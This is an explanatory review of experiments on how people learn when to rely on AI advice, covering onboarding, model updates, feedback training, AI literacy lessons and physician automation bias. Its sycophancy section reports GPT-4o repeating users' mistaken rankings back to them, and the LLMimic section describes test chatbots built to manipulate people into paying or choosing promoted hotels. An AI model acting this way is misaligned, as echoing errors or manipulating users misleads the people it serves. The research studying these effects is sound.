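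These tutorials taught people about fake reviews, which raises Ph, but unlike IntegrAI's lessons, they didn't teach when to distrust the AI. The AI had classified all ten examples correctly, so people never saw it fail. Such a tutorial makes most sense where the AI uses patterns its users don't know. A further experiment compared the simple model with BERT, a more complex language model that classified 91% of the reviews correctly. People did better with tutorials and explanations from the simple model, even though it was less accurate.

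### One chatbot, many subjects

A chatbot's strengths vary by subject, but people have trouble judging it separately in each. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that experiment participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. Someone who has just seen a chatbot write good code may expect its legal advice to be good too, and an error in one subject can undermine trust in another where it does well. A lesson about one subject therefore has to overcome expectations that users bring from others.

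Using a system doesn't reliably teach people when to rely on it either. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people learned about a translation system by using its output to answer questions. Those who knew the source language well or moderately well became better at anticipating its errors, but those with only basic knowledge struggled. People noticed missing content and garbled sounds most easily and had the most trouble detecting errors related to the topic. This is a reason to tell people about topic-related weaknesses, as IntegrAI's rules for the exam questions largely did. A transcript of what the system had heard also helped people, whereas highlighting suspected errors encouraged over-reliance.

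### When the model changes

The onboarding experiments tested people in the same session as the lessons, so they can't show how much people remember a month later. By then the lessons may be out of date, because developers keep updating their models.

An update can make users' final decisions worse even if it makes the AI more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe updates that conflict with what users have learned from experience. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 20 it gets wrong and decides those correctly alone. An update fixes ten of the old errors but introduces five new ones, so the AI is now right in 85 cases. The ten corrections don't help, because the user was already overruling the AI in those cases. But the user accepts the five new errors, so the number of correct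 final decisions falls from 100 to 95.

Tests on data from three high-stakes fields showed that ordinary training methods do not prevent such new errors. Bansal and colleagues propose penalising them during retraining, which lets the designer choose how much accuracy to give up for continuity.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites work by Bansal's team in which people's accuracy with an AI fell sharply after an update and returned to its earlier level as they relearned how it behaved. In a hospital, patients would be harmed by the errors made during that period. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for one patient before an update and another after it, and get different diagnoses without knowing why. Hatherley adds that hospitals may update their copies of a system separately, each with its own data. A doctor who had learned the system's weak areas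 at one hospital could then be misled at another.

The comparison by Stringham and colleagues suggests how quickly such lessons become outdated for language models. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was error-prone in five skills, which accounted for 38% of its mistakes. GPT-4o was error-prone in only one, which accounted for 11%. Someone who had learned to avoid the older model for all five skills would have kept avoiding the newer one for at least four that no longer counted as error-prone. As models improve, outdated warnings mostly cause under-reliance. An outdated rule to rely on the AI is rarer but more dangerous, because the user has no reason to check.

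Developers can provide new lessons with each new model. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis after an update and showing users the revised descriptions. With IntegrAI, the developer could reuse the answers of people working alone but would have to collect the new model's answers. The developer would probably also need new data on people's habits, since the previous lessons will have changed those habits. The original data for the traffic-light task came from only 25 people, so collecting new data need not be expensive.

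Users may be fairly receptive to this teaching when a new model is released. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model can prompt people to start exploring again. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that users treated new releases as changes to the capability and reliability of a system they knew. But an unannounced update gives users no such cue, and they will keep applying their old rules until enough of those rules have failed.

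## Training users on the AI's errors and their own

People can adjust their reliance on an AI by practising on cases and finding out where it or they went wrong, instead of learning rules about where it fails. Feedback on the AI's answers should correct Pm, their estimate of how likely the AI is to be right, and feedback on their own answers should correct Ph, their estimate of how likely they are to be right themselves. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested the two kinds of feedback in separate experiments. Both experiments used a two-stage design before and after the training, so they give both reliance ratios at each point.

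### Debugging the AI

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they saw the AI's verdict, with the ten words that had influenced it most highlighted. People judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it. The AI was right on eight of the ten each time, but participants did not know this and never learned their own scores.

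The training, which the researchers called debugging after the way programmers look for errors in code, consisted of eight more reviews. Participants could re-mark each highlighted word on a five-point scale from "deceptive" to "genuine", and they had to say whether the AI's verdict was right. The screen then showed the answer and the words they should have changed. In one review, the AI had marked "hotel" as deceptive although it was neutral. The researchers hoped that people who had caught the AI's mistakes and bad reasons would examine its later advice more critically. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback.

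The AI was right on four of the eight reviews and wrong on the other four. In each set of four, two reviews had highlights that made the right answer easy to see and two did not. The 177 people who did the exercise saw the reviews in one of three orders:

- Random.
- Best first: right advice with helpful highlights came first, and wrong advice with unhelpful highlights came last.
- Worst first: this was the reverse.

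| | All who did the exercise: before | After | Worst-first group: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how often the AI was right, out of 10 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

People underestimated the AI both before and after the exercise. Their estimates rose slightly in the best-first group, from 5.9 to 6.1, but did not become significantly more accurate in any group. Final accuracy fell significantly because people relied less on the AI, which was better at the task than they were.

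The exercise did not make people more selective either, since they became warier only of good advice. In disagreements where only the AI was right, they followed it 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. Where only they were right, they followed it 36% of the time before and 39% afterwards. The figures for bad advice are rough, since each person saw only two wrong verdicts per batch.

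### Did early errors put people off?

He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early in the exercise gave people a bad impression of it, which lowered their reliance. They cite other research in which bad first impressions had this effect. The main support in their own data is that relative AI reliance fell most in the worst-first group.

The worst-first group started higher than the others, though, so it had further to fall. Going by the published averages, relative AI reliance in the other two groups fell from about 0.36 to about 0.30, and all the groups ended at nearly the same level. The order of the exercise can't explain the worst-first group's higher start, because the group had not yet done the exercise. The researchers also counted the people who scored at least 80% after the exercise without simply accepting all the AI's advice. There were 14 in the best-first group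 and nine in each of the other two, which the researchers take as partial support for an effect of order. But there were 11 in the slightly smaller control group, so these differences look like chance.

The exercise may not have reduced reliance at all. The researchers found no significant differences when they compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group. People may have relied on the AI less in the second batch because they were tired. The session took 51 minutes on average, not the 30 the researchers had expected.

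Two features of the exercise could explain why it failed to improve people's judgment, whatever order they saw the reviews in. People got feedback only on the practice reviews, where the AI was right half the time, compared with 80% on the others, so the feedback understated the AI's accuracy. The researchers also chose at random which practice reviews would come with wrong advice, so people could learn that the AI made mistakes but not how to recognise the reviews it was likely to get wrong.

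### Showing people their own mistakes

People may also reject good advice because they overrate their own ability. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they did. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this overestimate and so improve reliance.

In their experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice reasoning questions about short paragraphs, in two batches of six. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers had been right. Between the batches, everyone answered the same four additional questions. People in the tutorial groups saw the correct answer after each one. If they had got it wrong, they also read an explanation, written by the researchers, of why the correct answer was right and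 theirs was not. The other groups got no feedback on these questions.

About 62 people got both the tutorial and explanations, 62 only the tutorial, 62 only explanations and 63 neither, which makes this one of the few direct tests of training against explanation. The explanations highlighted the phrases the AI had weighted most heavily. Everyone had to wait 30 seconds before submitting an answer, so even the group with neither aid experienced a mild form of cognitive forcing.

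In the second batch, neither the tutorial nor the explanations significantly affected accuracy or either reliance ratio, and there was no sign that they worked better together. The tutorial's effect on relative AI reliance was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and the paper does not report its direction. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed small effects.

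He and colleagues think the tutorial had opposite effects on two kinds of people, and that these effects cancelled out. The table covers the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their scores in the first batch.

| | Had overestimated (50 people): before | After | Had underestimated (37 people): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
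| Relative AI reliance | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

People who had overestimated themselves improved on both ratios, though not significantly after the correction, while those who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse on both. Both groups became more accurate at estimating their own scores, with the average error falling from 1.7 questions to 1.1.

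Luck alone could produce this pattern. Suppose someone knows they have a 57% chance of getting each question right, which was the average in this experiment. They would expect to get three or four of the six questions right, but either guess would match their actual score only about 29% of the time. The study would class them as misjudging themselves the other 71% of the time, and it classed 70% of the people who took the tutorial that way.

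Some of them surely did misjudge themselves. But people who were unlucky in the first batch would tend to be classed as overestimating themselves, and people who were lucky as underestimating themselves. In the second batch, both would move back towards the average even if the tutorial did nothing. The researchers could have checked for this by looking at the same two kinds of people in the groups without the tutorial, but they analysed these changes only among people who took it.

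People in the second group, who had underestimated themselves, switched to the AI's answer as often as before, and they gave up right answers for wrong ones much more often. These figures do not fit well with the researchers' suggestion that this group came to feel superior to the AI, or lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes. Either change should have made people hold on to their own answers.

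The paper also reports that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. This finding is partly circular because the researchers measured self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score, so a higher score automatically makes an overestimate smaller.

A similar problem affects the claim that overconfidence causes under-reliance. In the first batch, people who overestimated themselves had a relative AI reliance of 0.27, compared with 0.58 for those whose estimates were accurate. But rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and a low score makes an overestimate more likely, so under-reliance may cause the overestimates instead. An experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, which the paper cites, provides better evidence because the researchers did not work out people's self-confidence from their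 scores. People who said they knew a task well trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less.

The experiment also did not measure Ph. People estimated their scores after seeing the AI's advice, and the tutorial gave feedback on their final answers. Someone who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one would have learned that their final answer was correct, but little about how well they would have done alone.

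### Practising without the AI

People who have already done a task well alone might be more willing to overrule bad advice later. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants saw pictures of tissue with 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease based on which colour was more common. An AI labelled each picture as positive or negative. It was wrong on every picture with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on all the others.

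In the relevant experiment, 197 people classified two sets of 40 pictures, one alone and one with the AI's labels. Half started alone and half with the AI. Each set included ten pictures of the kind the AI got wrong.

| Share of these pictures that people got wrong | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Alone first, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |

People who first practised alone, and classified 93% of these pictures correctly, then did as badly with the AI as people who had used it from the start. Across both groups, 81% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, which means many followed its labels despite knowing it was fallible. Error rates varied widely between people, which suggests that some accepted nearly all of the wrong labels and others almost none.

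The practice came without feedback on each picture, so people may not have known how good they were. Unlike an AI-second design, practice beforehand also doesn't make people keep looking at each case once they can read the AI's label. Even combining practice with an AI-second design may not be enough. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. They did 150 trials alone, then 300 more in which they answered before seeing a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they still changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. Everyone had done the unaided trials, so the experiment cannot show whether those trials reduced the effect.

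The second row of the table shows that people who started with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone, at nearly five times the rate of people who had never used it. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, the error rate fell by about half once the AI was gone but stayed well above that of people who had worked alone throughout. This is another reason to be careful about how people learn a task, since a trainee who learns with a biased AI may pick up its errors as if they were part of the job.

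A warning helped more than practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task and found that people picked up less of the AI's bias when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, although people who got it still made more mistakes than people without AI. But people working alone rarely made mistakes on this task, so the AI could hardly improve their answers and scepticism did no harm. With the hotel reviews, where the AI was better than the participants, the same scepticism could have lowered their scores.

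### What the feedback has to contain

Feedback that only reveals whether the AI was right can change how much people rely on it without helping them choose when to. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who were shown the correct answers relied less on a chatbot that had misled them. But when they were unsure about the final question, they accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing something about the question did help students tell true answers from false ones. In the first round, before any feedback, they accepted 84% of the true answers that contradicted a firm opinion of theirs and 57% of the false ones.

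To improve these choices, feedback has to link the AI's errors to something people can see before they decide. Suppose a trainee and an AI disagree on 20 practice reviews, and the AI is right on 12. A trainee who learns only this total should follow the AI every time, and would be right on 12. Now suppose the feedback also shows that the AI was right on ten of the 11 short reviews but only two of the nine long ones. A trainee who follows the AI on short reviews and keeps their own answer on long ones would be right on 17. People can learn such patterns if they exist. The participants who learned to correct an AI's overconfident scores had a useful signal on every trial and got immediate feedback. The debugging exercise gave feedback too, but its errors had no pattern.

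The comparison also needs the trainee's unaided answers. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that looks back on both Delft experiments, concludes that accurate self-assessment is not enough and that tutorials should show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI. It suggests a dashboard that compares the two across tasks. The most useful cases to show are those where the user and the AI disagree.

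There should be many practice cases, and the AI should be right about as often on them as in real use. If it isn't, the trainer should say that the errors are over-represented. The self-assessment tutorial had four questions, and the AI was right on two. A participant with a 57% chance of getting each question right had about a 42% chance of getting at least three right, which would make them seem more accurate than the AI when they were actually less accurate.

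Researchers can easily misjudge whether training has worked if they rely on a single score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw an AI's advice in one of four displays, which varied in detail. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. But people with the fullest display were no better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and it was right in 75% of cases. To rule this out for a training programme, researchers need to report both reliance ratios, compare them with those of a randomly assigned untrained group, and include far more than two wrong answers per batch.

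## General lessons in how AI works

Practice with feedback, like onboarding, teaches people about one AI doing one kind of task. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters, homework and medical questions would need a separate course for each, and new ones when the model changed. Lessons in AI literacy instead cover how AI systems in general work and fail, and how to use and check them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that even skilled professionals accept plausible mistakes, especially when they lack the time to check or have never learned where AI tends to go wrong.

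A general lesson can correct people's estimate of how often AI is right. But the lesson applies equally to every answer, so it can make people more selective about which answers they rely on only if it also gives them a way to check a particular answer.

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied, before ChatGPT existed, how lessons in machine learning affect the public's reliance on AI. Many later studies did not measure reliance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers usually judge AI literacy tools only by how literate people say they have become.

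### Chatbots that repeat their users' errors

What users write to a chatbot affects the advice they get, a difficulty that earlier systems did not have. Language models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether a lesson could protect people from this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*.

The 60 participants had little experience with chatbots and were 50 years old on average. In each of four imaginary survival scenarios, they ranked a set of items alone, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared these rankings with those of experts, which GPT-4o had not been given. Their score reaches 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top places. In its standard form, sixth place counts about a third as much as first.

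The researchers then traced how mistakes passed from the user to the chatbot and back:

1. People's first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average, meaning items that were not among the experts' choices.
2. For each additional wrong item in a first ranking, GPT-4o's recommended top six contained about 0.26 more. Someone who started with four wrong items therefore got advice with about one more wrong item than someone who started with none.
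3. The more of a user's errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse its advice was. Advice that repeated all of them scored about 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, after adjusting for how much the advice and the user's ranking overlapped in general.
4. Final rankings were worse too, by about 0.09 when GPT-4o repeated all of the user's errors instead of none.

Advice that overlapped more with the user's ranking was better on average, once the researchers accounted for repeated errors, because much of what users had chosen was right. But the people who most needed correction got the worst advice, and they could easily mistake advice that repeated their own ranking for a second opinion.

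These are correlations, and the researchers did not report what GPT-4o would have recommended to someone who had said nothing about their own views. People and language models may independently choose some of the same items because those items seem useful. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, a chatbot's diagnoses matched the physician's far more often when it had been given them, so at least part of the effect is probably copying.

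Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may copy a user's ranking without any tendency to please. A language model predicts likely text from the conversation so far, so an item the user has already mentioned becomes more likely to appear again. If so, users may reduce the copying more by leaving their own ranking out of the conversation than by asking the chatbot to be critical.

### What the lesson changed

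Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. The control group then learned five general guidelines for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism, and requesting evidence.

Neither lesson detectably changed how accurate people's final rankings were. The two groups did about equally well, and neither did significantly better after the lessons than before. Because both groups saw the general video, only the before-and-after comparison can show whether it helped. Fatigue or lost interest could have hidden any benefit, and a comparison with an untrained group would have shown whether they did.

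The lesson on sycophancy did affect the conversations. The odds that GPT-4o gave a wrong item the same rank as the user had were about three quarters lower than in the control group. But the share of users' wrong items that it repeated anywhere in its list was not significantly lower.

The paper's abstract describes this as a significant improvement in the AI's advice, which seems overstated because the paper reports no increase in the advice's score. A related measure was how closely GPT-4o's order of the wrong items followed the user's. The group that learned about sycophancy had also started higher on this measure than the control group, so some of its later fall may have been a return to the average.

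### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues tried a more active lesson, an online tutorial called LLMimic in which people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating model answers. Finally, they choose between two acceptable replies, and a score shows which one the training would reward. After each choice, a short note explains an idea such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

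The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Afterwards, people rated their own AI literacy on ten statements, with a maximum total score of 70. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 and the video group 51.4, a clear difference of just over half a standard deviation.

This shows that people felt more knowledgeable, but not that they knew more. Among other things, the tutorial group rated itself higher on choosing a useful tool to program an AI. A game about predicting words and picking replies hardly teaches that, so part of the increase may be general confidence.

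Trust in AI did not follow the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, it fell from 5.1 to 4.7 in the tutorial group and from 4.9 to 4.5 in the video group, and the falls did not differ significantly. Fan and colleagues suggest that both lessons lowered trust because they discussed AI's limitations. Lessons can lower trust by different amounts, though. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, a randomised trial about asking ChatGPT health questions, average trust was 3.17 without a lesson, 2.84 after a lesson in images and 2.58 after an animation.

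A third measure was LLMimic's effect on behaviour. After the lesson, each participant talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no stated purpose, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Persuasion counted as successful if the person paid or chose a promoted hotel.

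The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the video group. If half the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result was barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Trust fell about equally in both groups, so a loss of trust can't explain the difference.

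Resisting persuasion also differs from relying appropriately on AI. A lesson that made people refuse everything would have scored best on this measure, but donating to a charity is not an error, and a featured hotel may be a good choice. Only the chatbot that asked for money without giving a reason was clearly one that people should have refused.

Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgment. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences. Oddly, people who had taken the tutorial spent about a third longer with the hotel-booking chatbot and rated it as more ethical, yet a smaller share of them chose the hotels it promoted.

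It is also unclear which part of the tutorial helped. The tutorial gave examples of manipulation, had people produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how language models use emotional appeals and personal details. Practice in recognising sales techniques might have worked just as well without any explanation of how language models learn.

### Trained physicians and wrong diagnoses

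*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who knew far more about their task than the participants in these experiments and had much longer training in AI. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources.

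The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see the recommendations unaltered and the other half to see them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which version each participant had seen.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
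| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors did not deter physicians from using it.

The averages include three cases with good advice, so they understate the harm in the cases with errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored only about 62% on the cases with errors, a drop of 23 points, and named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of them. Many physicians, then, either caught the error or never looked at the advice.

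Following wrong advice explains only part of that drop. A physician who gets a wrong recommendation also loses the help that a right one would have given, and so would score lower even after ignoring it. The trial had no group without AI, so its results cannot separate the two losses. In another trial, by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% before they saw any AI advice. If the physicians in Pakistan would have done about as well alone, which is only a guess, roughly ten of the 23 points came from losing that help and the other 13 from being misled.

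The trial is easy to misread as evidence that AI training doesn't work. Every participant had taken the course, so the comparison shows how much wrong advice harms trained physicians, but not whether training reduced the harm. To find that out, researchers would need untrained physicians as well, again with and without errors in the advice:

Harm prevented by training = fall in score among untrained physicians − fall in score among trained physicians

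The course would have prevented 11 points of harm if errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, but none if they lowered them by 14. It could also have increased the harm, for example by making physicians more confident that they would notice a mistake. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate randomised trial, cannot isolate the effect of training either, because all 60 physicians it recruited had AI training.

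The trial in Pakistan showed that 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, did not make physicians safe from wrong advice. Working conditions could make them more vulnerable. The trial's registration, as listed by MedPath, names time pressure, tiredness and difficult cases as factors that can worsen automation bias.

### Recognising the error at hand

A physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular diagnosis is one of them. Even if physicians in the trial had known that exactly half the AI's recommendations were wrong, they would not have known which ones. They would have had good reason to prefer their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the AI, but they would then have lost its help in the three cases where it was right.

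Later evidence suggests that trained physicians do better when they are shown which recommendations are doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

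The trial provided both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The case ratings are the more likely cause, since the test score may well have been misleading when the researchers had made half the advice wrong. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other language models may easily detect errors that researchers planted but may make the same genuine mistakes as ChatGPT and give them a green light.

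Expertise in the task itself also helps people recognise errors. *Augmentation or erosion* breaks down the results of Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment by radiologists' experience. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right about 45% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and inexperienced ones 20%, although the three groups were otherwise almost equally accurate.

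For some errors, a general lesson is enough because the check is simple. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Someone who knows that chatbots invent citations can look each one up, without any special skill in spotting false ones.

A school experiment shows that a short lesson can teach people to make such checks. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, the pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt or asking again. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Nobody had told them that three of the prompts left out important information.

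| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at telling good answers from bad ones, and their own final answers were modestly better. They asked the follow-up questions where the chatbot's first answer was likely to be poor, so they had not simply become warier of everything. The evidence that they became more selective about accepting prompts is weaker, because they rejected more prompts overall and the researchers could not establish that the effect was larger for incomplete prompts than for complete ones.

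The comparison has other weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and their analysis of 116 pupils excluded 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent, their absence made the workshop look better. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking also did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did, which is a reason to be careful with self-rated literacy.

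The workshop may have succeeded where the survival lesson failed because pupils could compare the prompt with the problem on paper and see what was missing. In the survival scenarios, people could compare the chatbot's ranking only with their own, which was often the source of the mistake. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice when a chatbot answered a complete, well-written question incorrectly.

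## Matching the method to the user's current trust

A warning, a lesson or a forced delay usually pushes everyone in the same direction. If it makes people more sceptical, it helps those who accept too much advice and harms those who already accept too little. A person can also move between these groups within an hour, after a run of good or bad answers. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI that tracks how much its user trusts it and changes its behaviour accordingly.

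Participants worked through 30 problems, each in three stages. They first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. Finally, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. This rating determined what they saw with the AI's next answer:

- Below 5: a supporting explanation, three or four sentences arguing for the answer.
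- From 5 to 8: nothing extra.
- Above 8: a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

One science question asked whether low pH or strong polarity makes water a good solvent for salts. In the counter-explanation for the right answer, strong polarity, GPT-4o wrote that low pH could help some salts dissolve. It had written both kinds of explanation in advance for every option.

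Laypeople with a degree answered two-option science questions and scored 67% alone. On the same questions, one version of the simulated AI scored 71% and gave accurate confidence figures, while another scored 64% and was overconfident. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictional patients and scored 74% alone.

In a first study without explanations, 60 laypeople and 20 doctors behaved much as the researchers expected. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures pool everyone's decisions, so they don't distinguish a doctor whose trust has just fallen from one who never trusted the AI. But the simulated AI made its mistakes at random, so a recent mistake was a poor reason to reject its next answer.

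### What the explanations achieved

For each kind of explanation, the researchers compared three groups. One never saw it, one saw it whenever the AI disagreed with them, and one saw it only when their trust crossed the threshold. Each group had 30 people in each version of the science task and 20 in the diagnosis task.

The researchers counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that people accepted. Someone who ignores the quality of the advice gets a total of 100%, whether they accept all of it, none of it or a random half. A fall in this total therefore means people are judging advice better, not just accepting more or less of it.

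The table compares the group whose explanations depended on trust with the group that got no explanations. Each range covers both versions of the science task and the diagnoses.

| | Supporting explanations, when trust was low | Counter-explanations, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Error the explanation was meant to reduce | 13–31% lower | 10–23% lower |
| Both errors added together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
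| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The paper's headline figures, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, are the largest effects in this table and come from different interventions. They are probably percentage points, since a 38-point fall in overreliance and underreliance combined would raise accuracy by about 19 points if the AI was right in half the disagreements.

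The typical benefit was much smaller. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, they disagree on about 43% of the science questions. A ten-point gain on those questions would be about four points across all questions answered while trust is low or high. The gain over a whole session would be smaller still, because trust is often between the thresholds. Across disagreements at every level of trust, the groups with trust-based explanations still did better in almost all comparisons, but by less.

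This broader comparison is also fairer. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but not to levels of trust, which the explanations could change. If an explanation restores trust among the users who are easiest to persuade, the users still at low trust are no longer comparable to the low-trust users in the other group. The data are also limited. When the researchers averaged by person and required at least three relevant cases from each, most groups had fewer than ten people left for either error at low or high trust.

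Explanations were less useful when people saw them at every disagreement. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate and even made low-trust users reject more correct advice in the science task with accurate confidence figures. High-trust users of the overconfident AI did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading arguments stopped believing any of them.

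This is a good reason to use explanations sparingly, but it does not establish that the user's trust is the best basis for deciding when to give them. No group saw the same number of explanations at random moments, so the benefit could come partly from showing fewer of them.

Using both kinds of explanation in one session combined their benefits. The researchers repeated this test on the science questions with a real language model, the small 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It reasoned through each question ten times, and the most common answer became its advice. Two groups of 30 people took part.

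| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5: rejected right advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Trust above 8: accepted wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Trust below 5 or above 8: both errors added together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Trust below 5 or above 8: final decision right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The accuracy gain of 9.4 points is a better guide to what a designer could expect than the headline 20%. People were also better at telling right advice from wrong advice. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points.

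This may be partly due to how the system chose its counter-explanations. The model produced ten lines of reasoning, and the system showed one that had led to the other answer. If all ten agreed, it had none to show. A counter-explanation was therefore a sign that the lines of reasoning had disagreed, although people could also see this from the model's confidence figure.

### A pause instead of an explanation

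Srinivasan and Thomason also tested ten-second pauses, but only on the science questions with accurate confidence figures. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was thinking, and its answer appeared ten seconds later. When trust was high, they saw the answer at once, with a request to consider it carefully, but had to wait before submitting their decision.

The "thinking" message did little to reduce the two errors combined, even when trust was low. The request to consider the answer reduced them when trust was high, and it made decisions more accurate. This pause came after the advice and only for people who seemed likely to accept too much of it, unlike the fixed 30-second wait in the meal experiment.

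The explanation helped users with too little trust, but the pause did not. This makes sense because someone who doubts an answer needs a reason to believe it, and waiting doesn't provide one. Both methods helped users with too much trust, and the pause has the advantage of needing no text that could be wrong.

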